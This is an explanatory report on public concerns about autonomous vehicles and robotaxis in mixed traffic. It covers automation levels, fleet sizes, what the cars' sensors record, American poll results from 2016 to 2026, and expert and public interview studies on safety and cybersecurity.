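# Public concerns about autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic: whether they work and what they record

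## Autonomous vehicles, mixed traffic and the data the cars record

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, at least within set places and conditions. Most people who encounter an AV encounter a robotaxi, which carries paying passengers, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. The first public trials, in Singapore and Pittsburgh in 2016, used about twenty cars in total, each with a person in front who could take over. Driverless fleets now operate commercially in American, Chinese and Gulf cities. They drive in mixed traffic, meaning on roads they share with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

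People raise two concerns wherever autonomous vehicles (AVs) appear. One is viability, or whether AVs can work safely, reliably and usefully on ordinary roads. The other is sensor data, which includes everything the car's cameras, lidar, radar and microphones record inside and outside it. An AV needs those sensors whenever it is moving, so it routinely records the street and the people on it. The two concerns conflict to some degree, because the sensors keep the car from hitting people, and removing them to protect privacy would make it drive worse.

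### Levels of automation

Regulators and carmakers use a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association, that sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may have warning beeps or emergency braking. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the person must still watch the road and be ready to correct it. A Level 3 system drives under narrow conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person may look away but must take back control on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its limits without needing a person to take over, and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere a human could, and no company runs one.

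Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles. Each may drive only within its operational design domain, which typically covers a mapped district, certain types of road and a range of weather. The operator can extend or shrink this domain. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, links a summer dip in ridership to a reduction of this kind. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took its cars off freeways for more than two months and began to put them back only at the end of July.

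For the public, the important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4 automation. If a Level 2 driver-assistance system misses a red light, the person behind the wheel is supposed to brake, and often does. In a Level 4 robotaxi, nobody aboard has that job. Brand names do little to make the distinction clear. Tesla sells its customers a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Someone who tells a pollster that they distrust "self-driving cars" may have either product in mind. The Austin service began in June 2025 with safety staff in the cars and opened rides without them to the public in January 2026, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘, 2026), a report for China's *National Business Daily*. The same report lists 17 known crashes in the Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026. All of them happened with a monitor aboard,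 so the figure is a poor guide to how the cars perform without one.

### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

Waymo has the largest American service by a wide margin. At the end of October, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that it operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next. The company has 4,000 vehicles and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates from around the start of September, which put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only a little over 50 each in Houston and Orlando. A resident of Houston could easily go weeks without seeing a Waymo car, while someone in San Francisco may pass them all day.

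Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to company figures that Hong quotes, and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. Hubbard, using figures that operators must file with California's Public Utilities Commission, puts that state's September total at 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that on 14 October anyone with the app could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where the company had been carrying riders since earlier in the year.

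Tesla's driverless operation is much smaller than Waymo's, but it is growing fast. In June, about 20 Tesla cars were running without a supervisor on board, all in Austin, while Waymo had 577 robotaxis authorised in Texas (刘). Tesla said on 3 September that its robotaxis had passed one million miles without safety monitors in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter alone.

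The best-known service in China is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. It provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and by then all of its operations in mainland Chinese cities ran without a driver, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. In October 2026 Baidu said it operated in 30 cities, a count that includes both paying services and test sites. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), which relays the company's results, lists a driverless commercial service in Dubai, where the fleet doubled over the quarter, as well as driverless tests on Hong Kong's airport island and road tests in London with the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft.

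### What makes mixed traffic hard

Road users settle many encounters informally, in ways that traffic law doesn't cover in detail. When two drivers reach a narrowed street at once, one flashes the headlights. A pedestrian steps half off the kerb to find out whether the next car will slow. At a junction where every road has a stop sign, drivers creep forward and make eye contact to work out who goes first. All of this assumes a person in each car, and nobody can make eye contact with an empty driver's seat. It is unclear how much eye contact matters, since at night or behind a bright windscreen pedestrians can hardly see the driver's face and judge by whether the car is slowing. But people still use a nod or a wave to settle awkward cases, whereas an AV can signal only through its movement, its lights and perhaps a display.

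AVs also have to deal with other people breaking traffic rules. People jaywalk, cyclists roll through stop signs, drivers speed, and a delivery van may block the lane so that the only way past is over a solid line. An AV that follows the law strictly may sit behind the van for a long time, while one programmed to bend the rule does what a nervous public expects of a careless machine. If pedestrians learn that a robotaxi will always yield, some will walk out in front of it. Each such stop keeps the pedestrian safe but delays the passenger and the bus behind, so a car can be safe but not very useful.

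Autonomous vehicles have the most trouble with unusual scenes, such as hoses across the road at a fire, cones that have moved since the morning, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Any one driver rarely meets these, but a fleet that drives 33.3 million miles a quarter in one state will meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about 33 times in that quarter. A human driver who has never seen a burst water main can usually work out what to do from general knowledge. Software may have no good match for the scene, and if the car cautiously stops, it can block a fire engine.

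Operators deal with this partly through remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise a driverless car. Typically, the software flags a scene it cannot classify with enough confidence, the car slows or stops, and a worker looks at its live camera pictures and answers a question (is this lane closed?) or suggests a path. The software continues to steer and brake, unlike in remote driving, where a person steers from afar. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard calculates as about 4 for every 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although the number of rides had fallen, so the need for help seems to grow with miles driven rather than the number of rides.

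Critics can fairly point out that "driverless" cars still rely on people, and operators can answer that one request for remote help every 200 miles is modest. That rate alone doesn't settle the dispute, because it counts a moment's hesitation at a double-parked van the same as a car stuck across a junction. Remote help also depends on a working phone network, and in 2023 some American robotaxis blocked roads after they lost their connection. It also means that a person occasionally watches live video of the street.

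### What each sensor captures

Outside cameras are the richest source of data, recording colour video in every direction. The car needs this video because only a camera can tell a red light from a green one or read a temporary sign. The same video shows faces, clothing, tattoos, companions, shopfronts, front doors and number plates. Anyone who knows a person can identify them from a clear image of their face, as can anyone with face-recognition software and photographs to compare. An official database links number plates to their registered owners.

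Lidar measures distance by firing rapid laser pulses and timing their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Millions of these measurements make up a three-dimensional cloud of points. A pedestrian appears in it as a grey figure with a height, build and gait but no facial features. These details could narrow down who somebody is, and a distinctive gait might identify them, but this takes far more effort than looking at a photograph.

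Radar does a similar job with radio waves, measuring distance from the delay of the echo and speed from the shift in its frequency. Rain and fog don't affect it much. Its image is coarse, showing a person as little more than a moving blob, so radar data alone doesn't identify anyone.

External microphones help the car's software detect sirens and judge their direction. They may also pick up conversations near the car, and people can be identified by their voices or by what they say. Whether the audio is kept depends on the operator's storage policy, which passers-by cannot check.

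Cabin cameras point at the passengers. Operators use them to check seat belts, find lost phones and see whether anyone has fallen ill or is smoking. Many cabins also have a microphone for calls to support staff. A passenger's face adds little identifying information because each ride is already linked to an account with a name, payment card, pick-up point and destination.

Tesla relies on cameras and doesn't use the lidar and detailed maps that Waymo uses. Analysts cited by 刘 say this lowers the cost of each car. Leaving out lidar does little for privacy, because cameras, which every company still uses, are the sensors that identify people best. Each frame also comes with a time and place, so a person with a blurred face who leaves the same front door at 7:40 each weekday is not very anonymous, especially when the fleet drives down the street several times a day.

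### Passengers, bystanders and consent

Bystanders are people an AV records who are neither its passengers nor its owner. Passengers give only weak consent, since few read the app's terms and a friend sharing the ride may never have seen them. But passengers know that the car belongs to Waymo or Baidu, get a ride in return for their data and can take a bus instead. Pedestrians passing the same car get no notice and are offered nothing in return. They may not know whose car it is, have no account through which to request the footage and can refuse only by staying off the street. The operator could not practically ask for their consent either, because the car passes thousands of people a day.

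The imbalance between passengers and bystanders is clearer when the cars drive empty. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 16 million miles.

Autonomous vehicles film people on public streets without their consent, but so do shop cameras, video doorbells and dashcams. American law mostly allows filming in public, and European data protection law lets companies process personal data on grounds other than consent. Autonomous vehicles also raise concerns about scale, because one company can control thousands of moving cameras, and about purpose. The sensor data is primarily used to drive the car, but it can also be used for other things, such as policing or advertising. A person may readily accept the first use and object strongly to the others, so a question that doesn't separate them will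 get a muddled answer.

### How researchers measure concern

Much of what anyone knows about public worry comes from four methods, and they can put the same worry in quite different places.

The most common poll format is a rating scale, on which people say whether they are very, somewhat or not at all concerned about each item on a list. This measures each worry separately, and people can say they are worried about everything, so the figures tend to be high and close together. Other polls make people set priorities by choosing a few items from the list, as a 2026 survey in London did by asking for three. If 100 people are all fairly concerned about data but slightly more concerned about crashes, hacking and lost jobs, a rating scale will show that all 100 are concerned about data, while a question that lets them pick three items will show none. Neither result is wrong, but they could lead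 to opposite headlines. The wording of the list also matters, since a single entry for "safety" will collect votes that would be divided if pollsters split it into crashes, hacking and software faults.

In open interviews, people raise concerns in their own words and the researcher then sorts the answers into themes. These interviews are the best way to learn why someone is worried and to find worries that no pollster thought to list. But the samples are small, often a few dozen people, so a theme that half of them mention may or may not be common across the city. Concerns about data are especially easy to miss, because many people have a lot to say about a taxi's cameras once the interviewer mentions them but don't think of them before that.

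Public comments, which people send to a regulator before it decides on a permit, take some effort to write and so come from those who care most. They are valuable for learning about specific incidents but a poor guide to how widely a view is held. One organised stakeholder group (people who share a position towards AVs, such as cyclists or taxi drivers) can fill a docket with near-identical letters, and operators can ask satisfied customers to write in too.

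Answers also depend on whether the question is about riding in an autonomous vehicle or sharing the road with one. Willingness to ride reflects price, curiosity and trust, and people can easily decline, but they can't opt out of sharing the road. A cyclist may gladly take a robotaxi home at night and still dislike having one close behind her in the morning, while a man who would never get into one may not mind them passing his house. The cabin camera matters when people ride, and the outside cameras matter when they share the road. Both questions usually measure perceived safety, meaning how safe people say they feel, which is distinct from how often crashes happen and can shift overnight after one bad video. Robotaxis operate in so few cities that many respondents to a national poll have never shared a street with one and are reporting a feeling about the idea.

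## What American polls have asked and found, 2016 to 2026

AAA, a federation of North American motoring clubs, began asking American drivers by 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who say yes has risen and fallen with no steady trend. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported 78% in early 2017, the same as a year before. *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reported a drop to 63% in late 2017 and a rise to 73% by May 2018. The rise came after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, that March. Teslarati (2024) reported 54% in 2021, 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The figure was 61% in January 2025, according to *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (FI Showroom, 2025).

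The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is the largest in the series. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, linked the high figures to well-publicised crashes in which people had relied too much on the technology already in their cars. That technology is driver assistance, so if Brannon is right, some of the fear AAA records about Level 4 cars, which most drivers have never seen, is a reaction to Level 2 cars.

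Smaller changes in the series may not reflect real shifts in opinion. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that AAA's January 2025 figures come from 888 drivers, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The difference between two surveys of that size has a margin of about six points, so chance could have produced the five-point fall from 2024. Over the same year, the share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13%, which is on the edge of what a sample this size can detect.

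About a quarter of drivers surveyed in 2025 neither feared nor trusted self-driving vehicles. In the same survey, 74% had heard of robotaxis and 53% said they would not choose to ride in one, including most younger drivers, so at least 8% of drivers were afraid but did not rule out riding in one. Asked what carmakers should work on, 78% gave priority to safety systems and 13% to self-driving, down from 18% in 2022.

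The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research arm, runs a separate yearly survey. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that licensed drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 assistance, trusted it more and saw it as safer. Their comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose, while their comfort with robotaxis and self-driving private cars fell. The researchers counted only drivers who already knew something about vehicle automation, so the decline doesn't come from people who had never heard of it. One possible reason comfort rose for trains but fell for cars is that trains run on their own tracks, away from cyclists and other drivers. Malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation.

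### Riding in the cars and sharing the road with them

AAA's figures cover only drivers, while the non-partisan Pew Research Center surveys all American adults, including those who walk, cycle or take the bus. In 2017 Pew found that more than half would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. Pew's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* reports that 63% said they would not want to in a November 2021 survey. Pew changed the wording between the two surveys and warns against treating the figures as a trend.

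The 2021 survey also asked how people would feel about sharing the road with driverless cars if the cars became widespread. Of those surveyed, 45% said they would not be comfortable, including 18% who would not be comfortable at all, while 21% said they would be extremely or very comfortable and about a third were in between. More people objected to riding in driverless cars than to sharing the road with them, though the two questions used different scales. Women were more likely than men to say they would be uncomfortable sharing the road (54% against 35%).

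People who had heard more about driverless cars viewed them more favourably. Among those who had heard a lot, 54% wanted to ride in one, compared with 32% of those who had heard a little and about 20% of those who had heard nothing. The shares who thought the cars were a good idea for society were 45%, 22% and 11%, respectively. Only 26% of adults had heard a lot.

People's expectations about crashes don't explain their reluctance very well. Some 39% thought widespread driverless cars would reduce road deaths and injuries, 27% thought they would increase them, and 31% expected little difference. Plenty of people who expected no harm to road safety still didn't want to ride in one. Many wanted more oversight. 87% said driverless vehicles should meet a higher testing standard than ordinary cars, and about 70% said regular accident reports, or labels marking the cars as driverless, would make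 them more acceptable.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 robotaxis were operating in several cities, and Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) named Waymo in its question. In summer 2025 YouGov asked people to choose between a taxi with a driver and one without. Four surveys followed in the first half of 2026. Pew returned to the subject, and Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports the results, while Pew Research Center (2026) gives the exact questions. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* uses data from the Transportation Heartbeat of America, a large academic survey of travel habits. The market research firm JD Power updated its yearly index in *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a University of Southern California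 (USC) survey of a single county.

| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marist Poll | 17–21 July 2025; 1,542 adults | How likely to try a service such as Waymo, if available | 56% not very likely or not likely at all |
| YouGov | 29 August 2025; 1,002 adults | Human or driverless taxi, at equal cost and convenience | 78% human, 9% driverless |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 adults | "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
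| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026; 8,567 adults | Comfort with riding alone in an AV, on a five-point scale | 24.7% somewhat or very comfortable |
| JD Power | April 2026; 2,898 vehicle owners | Seven questions on comfort and intent to buy, combined | 39 out of 100 |
| *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* | 20 February–10 May 2026; 1,280 Los Angeles County residents | How safe AVs are from crashes | 9% safe |

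Much of the spread in poll results comes from wording. Up to 44% of Americans were open to trying a robotaxi in Marist's poll, but six weeks later only 9% told YouGov they would pick one over a taxi with a driver. Both can be true, since many people would try something once without preferring it. Results are closer when the questions are alike. In Pew's survey, 23% were at least somewhat comfortable with riding, close to the 24.7% in the Heartbeat survey and JD Power's figure of fewer than one in four.

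Pew found that 5% of adults ride in driverless cars, and the Heartbeat survey found that 7% have ridden in one. Part of the gap may come from Pew's wording, "Do you ever ride", because someone who took one trip on holiday could honestly answer no.

Of the six surveys, only Heartbeat included a question about being near an AV on foot or on a bicycle. It found that 22.0% of adults were comfortable with that, and 24.5% with driving alongside one. Comfort was lowest for sharing an AV ride with strangers, at 16.1%, which suggests that some of the unease is about other passengers rather than the software. In Pew's 2021 survey, more than half of adults were at least somewhat comfortable sharing the road with AVs. The gap between that result and Heartbeat's 24.5% doesn't measure how much opinion moved, because Pew asked about an imagined future and Heartbeat used a scale with a midpoint.

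JD Power's respondents named personal safety as their leading concern (60%), followed by how the car would handle an emergency (58%) and how it would cope with conditions such as bad weather and heavy traffic (51%). All three are doubts about whether the vehicles work. Trust also depended on the errand, with 54% having high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food but 31% to carry children. Carrying goods in self-driving commercial vehicles got the highest comfort score in the study, at 46, yet only 16% of people were comfortable sharing the road with a self-driving semi-truck.

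Los Angeles County has one of the largest robotaxi fleets in the country, and USC found that 5% of residents had used a driverless service in the previous year, compared with 28% for ride-hailing with a driver. Only 9% considered AVs safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. The researchers note that residents may distrust Waymo's technology or how other drivers will react to it, and that their question didn't distinguish between the two. However, 23% thought driverless rides were safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft. Among women the figures were 21% and 13%, and having no driver may be the main attraction for those travelling alone.

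Public opinion seems to have shifted slightly in the companies' favour later in 2026. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), published by Scripps News on 1 October, reported that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, though many were not ready to give up driving completely. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that more people would consider using Waymo, but that the public's general impression of the company had worsened. Expectations of driverless cars have risen more than enthusiasm for them. In a Gallup poll from autumn 2025, reported by Gizmodo, 31% thought driverless cars would be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018, but only 19% thought they were likely to own or lease one in the next 20 years.

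### Familiarity and self-selection

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. In Pew's 2026 survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. In the Heartbeat survey, 72% of riders were comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) found the same pattern, with confidence at 76% among robotaxi riders, 56 points higher than among non-riders.

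The industry's usual explanation is that riding in an autonomous vehicle removes people's fear of it. Matthew Conde, of the motoring club AAA Idaho, argues that most people have never seen a fully autonomous vehicle and that some fears may quickly subside as personal experience makes the vehicles less mysterious. Another explanation is that people who already liked the idea were the first to try it, in which case a ride might change very little.

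Pew's numbers are consistent with self-selection. Of every 1,000 adults, about 50 have ridden in a robotaxi, and 20 of those are very comfortable. Of the 930 who have not, about 47 are very comfortable. If riding has never changed anyone's mind, then 67 of the 1,000 were very comfortable to begin with, and 20 of them (30%) went on to ride, compared with about 3% of the rest. Very comfortable people would then be roughly nine times as likely as others to have ridden, which is a big difference but a plausible one for a new service in a few cities. Batur and Pendyala found that adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and that people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education.

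The demographics of riders also suggest self-selection. Riders in 2026 were disproportionately male, under 45 and highly educated. In 2021, when hardly anyone could have taken a driverless ride, Pew already found the most interest among men, adults under 50 and graduates, and 59% of men under 50 wanted to try one. JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) describes robotaxi riders as "new-tech adopters".

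Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, because residents don't decide whether Waymo comes to town. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that people in cities where Waymo operates are more likely to accept AVs, while most people elsewhere remain sceptical. A Texas poll by a campaign group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, found that 36% of people in Austin thought the cars were safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, as Fox 4's *Poll* (2026) reported. Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, and Waymo has only a small fleet in Houston. This is modest evidence that living among the cars makes people more accepting of them. But companies choose where to launch, and Austin had a young, technical population before any robotaxi arrived. Los Angeles also suggests the effect may be small, since few of its residents think the cars are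 safe from crashes.

Trends over time give less support to the familiarity argument. JD Power found that 58% of consumers could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024, yet its confidence index was 39 in both years. If learning about AVs made people like them, as the 2021 gap between well-informed and uninformed people might suggest, the index should have risen. People may have learned more, much of it bad news. Bryan Reimer, an MIT research scientist who works with JD Power on the study, concludes that larger pilots and public education won't be enough without open performance data and clear accountability.

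Too few people have ridden in autonomous vehicles to move a national poll much. Even if riding caused the whole 51-point gap in the Heartbeat survey, rides so far would have raised comfort nationwide by less than four points.

Three in four adults in the Heartbeat survey wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders and non-riders held both views equally often. But riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to say they would sooner step out in front of an AV than in front of a car with a driver. That is a sign of trust, and it could also leave robotaxis stuck behind pedestrians.

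A proper test would question the same people before and after their first ride, ideally with free rides assigned at random. Pew drew both of its surveys from the same standing panel, so it could in principle check what its 2026 riders said in 2021, if they answered both surveys. Until someone does either, the most likely explanation is that self-selection accounts for much of the gap and that riding somewhat reduces the fear of riding. It is even less clear how much fear eases among people who only encounter the cars on the street.

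### Expected job losses

In Pew's 2021 survey, 83% of adults thought that if driverless cars became widespread, many people who drive or deliver for a living would definitely or probably lose their jobs. More adults expected this than any other effect Pew listed. Behram Wali of the University of California San Diego analysed the answers of 4,631 adults from the survey. According to the university's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, about 85% of them expected job losses. More than 46% thought the cars would widen the gap between rich and poor, and about 6% thought they would narrow it.

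Wali's main finding is that people who knew more about AVs, used the internet more often, or had more education and income were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to expect them to harm jobs and equality. People on lower incomes and those outside big cities were less willing to ride and also had strong economic concerns. Publicity might therefore attract more riders without easing those concerns, and Wali recommends combining it with retraining for drivers and a stronger safety net.

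"Fear" is a strong word for these results, though, because Pew asked people what they thought would happen, and someone can expect taxi drivers to lose work and still think the cars are worth having. That may well describe the educated enthusiasts in Wali's analysis. The answers also date from 2021, before most Americans could observe how a robotaxi service affected drivers.

### Privacy in the polls

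The big American polls have hardly asked about privacy. AAA's yearly question is about fear and trust, and Pew's two questions in 2026 were about riding and comfort. Heartbeat's questions covered comfort in four situations and agreement with six statements, on matters such as manual control and public investment. JD Power's index covers seven topics, from public transit to buying a car. None of these mentions what the cars record or who may see it.

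Pew's 2021 survey came closest to asking about what the cars record. In it, 76% of adults said the cars' computers would be easily hacked, but the question specified hacking "in ways that put safety at risk", so it covered losing control of the car and not an operator keeping street video for years. The survey also asked which measures might make driverless cars more acceptable. The options included accident reports, labels, separate lanes and a licensed driver on board, but no limit on filming or on keeping the footage.

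None of these polls gave people a way to say they were worried about the cameras, so the lack of figures doesn't show whether Americans mind them. The researchers Lee and Hess asked about data directly in a separate academic survey.

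## Experts and the public compared in one interview study

*A comparison of the views of experts and the public* (Swain, Truelove and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the two groups worry about different things. The researchers, from two universities in Queensland, Australia, interviewed 11 AV experts, whose fields included optometry, engineering, computer science and psychology, and held eight focus groups with 34 members of the public. They sorted what people said into 12 themes and grouped the themes by the feeling behind them.

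| Category | Themes |
| --- | --- |
| Positive | How dangerous ordinary cars are; mobility for more people; better use of time and space; getting used to AVs; gains in safety |
| Mixed | Trust; legal challenges |
| Negative | Technological challenges; the complexity of monitoring; the danger of a mixed fleet; loss of driving skill; cybersecurity |

Both groups were mostly enthusiastic about AVs, with a sceptical minority in each. This is more positive than American polls suggest, though people who agree to discuss self-driving cars may like the subject more than most. The samples are also far too small for percentages. With 11 experts, each expert is about nine percent of the group, and "a minority" could be one person or five. Five positive and five negative themes don't mean that opinion was evenly split, because a theme is a topic that came up clearly enough for the researchers to name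 it.

The formats also differed, as the experts were interviewed and the laypeople spoke in focus groups of about four. In a focus group, one person's story about a hacked car can prompt the others to voice similar worries, and a shy sceptic may keep quiet. The format could therefore explain part of any difference between the experts and the public.

Privacy is not one of the 12 themes. People may have mentioned the cars' cameras while talking about trust or cybersecurity, but filming passers-by did not become a separate topic, even though they could have raised it.

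### The five negative themes

The list of themes combines the two groups, so it doesn't show which group raised a worry more often or what each meant by it. Other interviews and surveys provide some of this information.

When experts talk about technological challenges, they often mean edge cases, situations so rare that the programmer may not have predicted them. *Exploring expert perceptions about the cyber security and privacy* (Liu, Nikitas and Parkinson, 2020) quotes a British professor who said that AVs may not understand such situations and can then be a hazard. Laypeople tend to give examples instead. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving* (2024), nearly all of the 41 participants named lack of trust as a key obstacle to using AVs, and their most common doubt was whether the car would perform safely and reliably. Some, like the professor, worried only about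 extreme or rare circumstances. Others doubted the car wherever something unexpected might happen, such as an animal running out, or wherever there were pedestrians or other drivers, as there are on nearly every city street.

These positions differ less as fleets grow, because a large fleet encounters rare events often. Some of the 41 also distrusted the companies and expected them to put under-tested software on the road, a concern that better engineering alone would not resolve.

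Monitoring is hard because a person who supervises a system that nearly always works will stop paying attention, and may then have only a few seconds to understand a situation and act. This is mainly a problem at Levels 2 and 3, where a person must still be able to take over. The specialists whom Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues interviewed for *A human factors perspective on automated driving* (2017) wanted the car to tell its driver what it can do and what it is currently doing. In everyday language, the 41 participants asked for much the same thing. They wanted to know when they could rely on the car, to see that it had noticed what was around it, and to take back control if they felt uneasy. Taking back control reassured them, but for a designer the handover is one of the most dangerous moments of the trip. A robotaxi has no handover because no one aboard has to monitor it, but its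 passengers lose that reassurance.

In cities with robotaxis, the danger of mixing automated and human-driven vehicles is the concern closest to daily life. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, reviewed the research on it, held what they call an informal expert interview, and then surveyed specialists around the world. By "socially compliant" driving they mean behaving predictably and as other road users expect where people have to negotiate, such as at roundabouts, merges and junctions without traffic lights. This includes following local habits and informal rules, since merging into a gap may be normal in one city and seem aggressive in another. According to Dong and colleagues, developers have traditionally concentrated on safety, efficiency, comfort and energy use, and research on social compliance remains sparse, especially on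 how driving norms differ between cultures.

The specialists in the survey endorsed the paper's framework for closing this gap. That is weak evidence for the framework, since people who answer a questionnaire about socially compliant driving probably think it matters. But it does show that specialists worry about mixed traffic too, and that some people who work on AVs consider the problem unsolved.

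Laypeople share the worry. Two Australian researchers, Dia and Matin, surveyed 562 people and described the results in The Conversation in March 2024. According to the version published in CiTTi Magazine as *Australians are open to self-driving vehicles*, roughly half supported the development of AVs, a third were undecided about many aspects of them, and almost a third were strongly concerned about AVs sharing the road with ordinary traffic. Some supporters may well have been concerned too, as in the Queensland discussions, where people who liked the idea of AVs also talked about the dangers of a mixed fleet.

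Experts and laypeople may differ over who is to blame. An American research scientist told Liu and colleagues that humans are the leading cause of AV accidents in California. On that view, the problem in mixed traffic is bad human driving. Many pedestrians and drivers would say instead that AVs should fit in with existing traffic. Both could be right about the same crash. If an AV stops where no human driver would and the car behind runs into it, the human has broken the law, but the AV has behaved in a way nobody expected. Under the definition of social compliance that Dong and colleagues use, the AV has the duty to be predictable.

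One worry is that people who let the car drive will lose driving skill because they get less practice. Some of the experts whom Liu and colleagues interviewed wanted a special licence for AV users, to make sure they can use the car safely. The 41 laypeople mentioned a different loss, the fun of driving. Both concerns are hard to reconcile with the wish to keep control. According to the headline of Dia and Matin's article, Australians want humans to retain ultimate control, and three in four adults in the American Heartbeat survey wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong. But a driver who takes over only in emergencies will have very little recent practice and will face the hardest conditions. Robotaxi passengers don't have this problem during a ride, although their skills may fade for the days when they drive themselves.

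### What cybersecurity experts ask of users

Cybersecurity is the negative theme with the most expert testimony. Between March and May 2019, Liu and colleagues interviewed 36 specialists for 30 to 40 minutes each about the cybersecurity and privacy of connected AVs, which exchange data with networks, road equipment or other vehicles. They had approached 100 specialists, mostly through LinkedIn, and interviewed those who agreed. The interviewees worked in nine countries, though 21 were in the UK. Sixteen were academics, and the others came from industry, government, consultancies and non-governmental organisations.

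The researchers drew six themes from the interviews: awareness, user and vendor education, safety, responsibility, legislation and trust. The experts worried that attackers could put passengers in danger, that companies would use personal data for advertising, profiling and tracking people's movements, and that no one had settled who would be liable after a successful attack. One German interviewee complained of a lack of transparency about what companies say and what they actually collect. Since the interviewers asked mainly about problems, the interviews can't show whether these experts were more or less worried overall than the public.

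Many of the experts' remedies were aimed at users. All the interviewees thought user-centred education should be a priority for investment. Some suggested teaching cybersecurity from elementary school, running television advertisements, or making users take a course and earn a licence. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that the experts strongly support the idea that the public knows too little.

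But the interviewers' questions encouraged this answer. According to Liu (2021), *Exploring Public Acceptance of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the project, interviewers asked, among other things, which common mistakes users make with cybersecurity and privacy, and what skills a user should have. Liu acknowledges that the answers would unavoidably touch on users' awareness and knowledge. The prominence of awareness and education among the six themes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

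Several of the experts also described problems that education can't easily fix. A British government specialist said that customers' consent does not ensure privacy, because most people accept the terms and conditions without fully reading or understanding them. Another said that many people worry about privacy but behave in ways that give their rights away. A Swedish researcher said that everyone has learned to ignore security warnings that appear too often and seem to have no effect.

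Liu and colleagues think the experts they interviewed overlooked how hard it is to educate users about risks that change constantly. They suggest it might be more effective to educate the engineers, developers and retailers who could otherwise introduce weaknesses. They still recommend compulsory training courses for users, which is hard to reconcile with their criticism of the experts.

Another proposal from the interviews is privacy by design, which means building the system to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it and store it securely. Some interviewees wanted these protections on by default. This approach requires no effort from users, and it is the only one of the experts' main remedies that could do much for bystanders. The education proposals are aimed at people who buy or ride in the car and can read a manual or take a course, but knowing how the cameras work would not stop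 them from recording a pedestrian.

Most American adults in Pew's 2021 survey already expected driverless cars to be easy to hack. Liu's follow-up survey of 1,162 people in the UK and China found that cybersecurity and privacy risks were crucial in shaping attitudes, but that the strongest predictors of whether someone intended to use an AV were how useful and easy to use it seemed. Larger comparisons often omit cybersecurity and privacy, so they can't be used to check this finding. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers 17 countries but has no data on either concern.

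### Whether people worry because they know less

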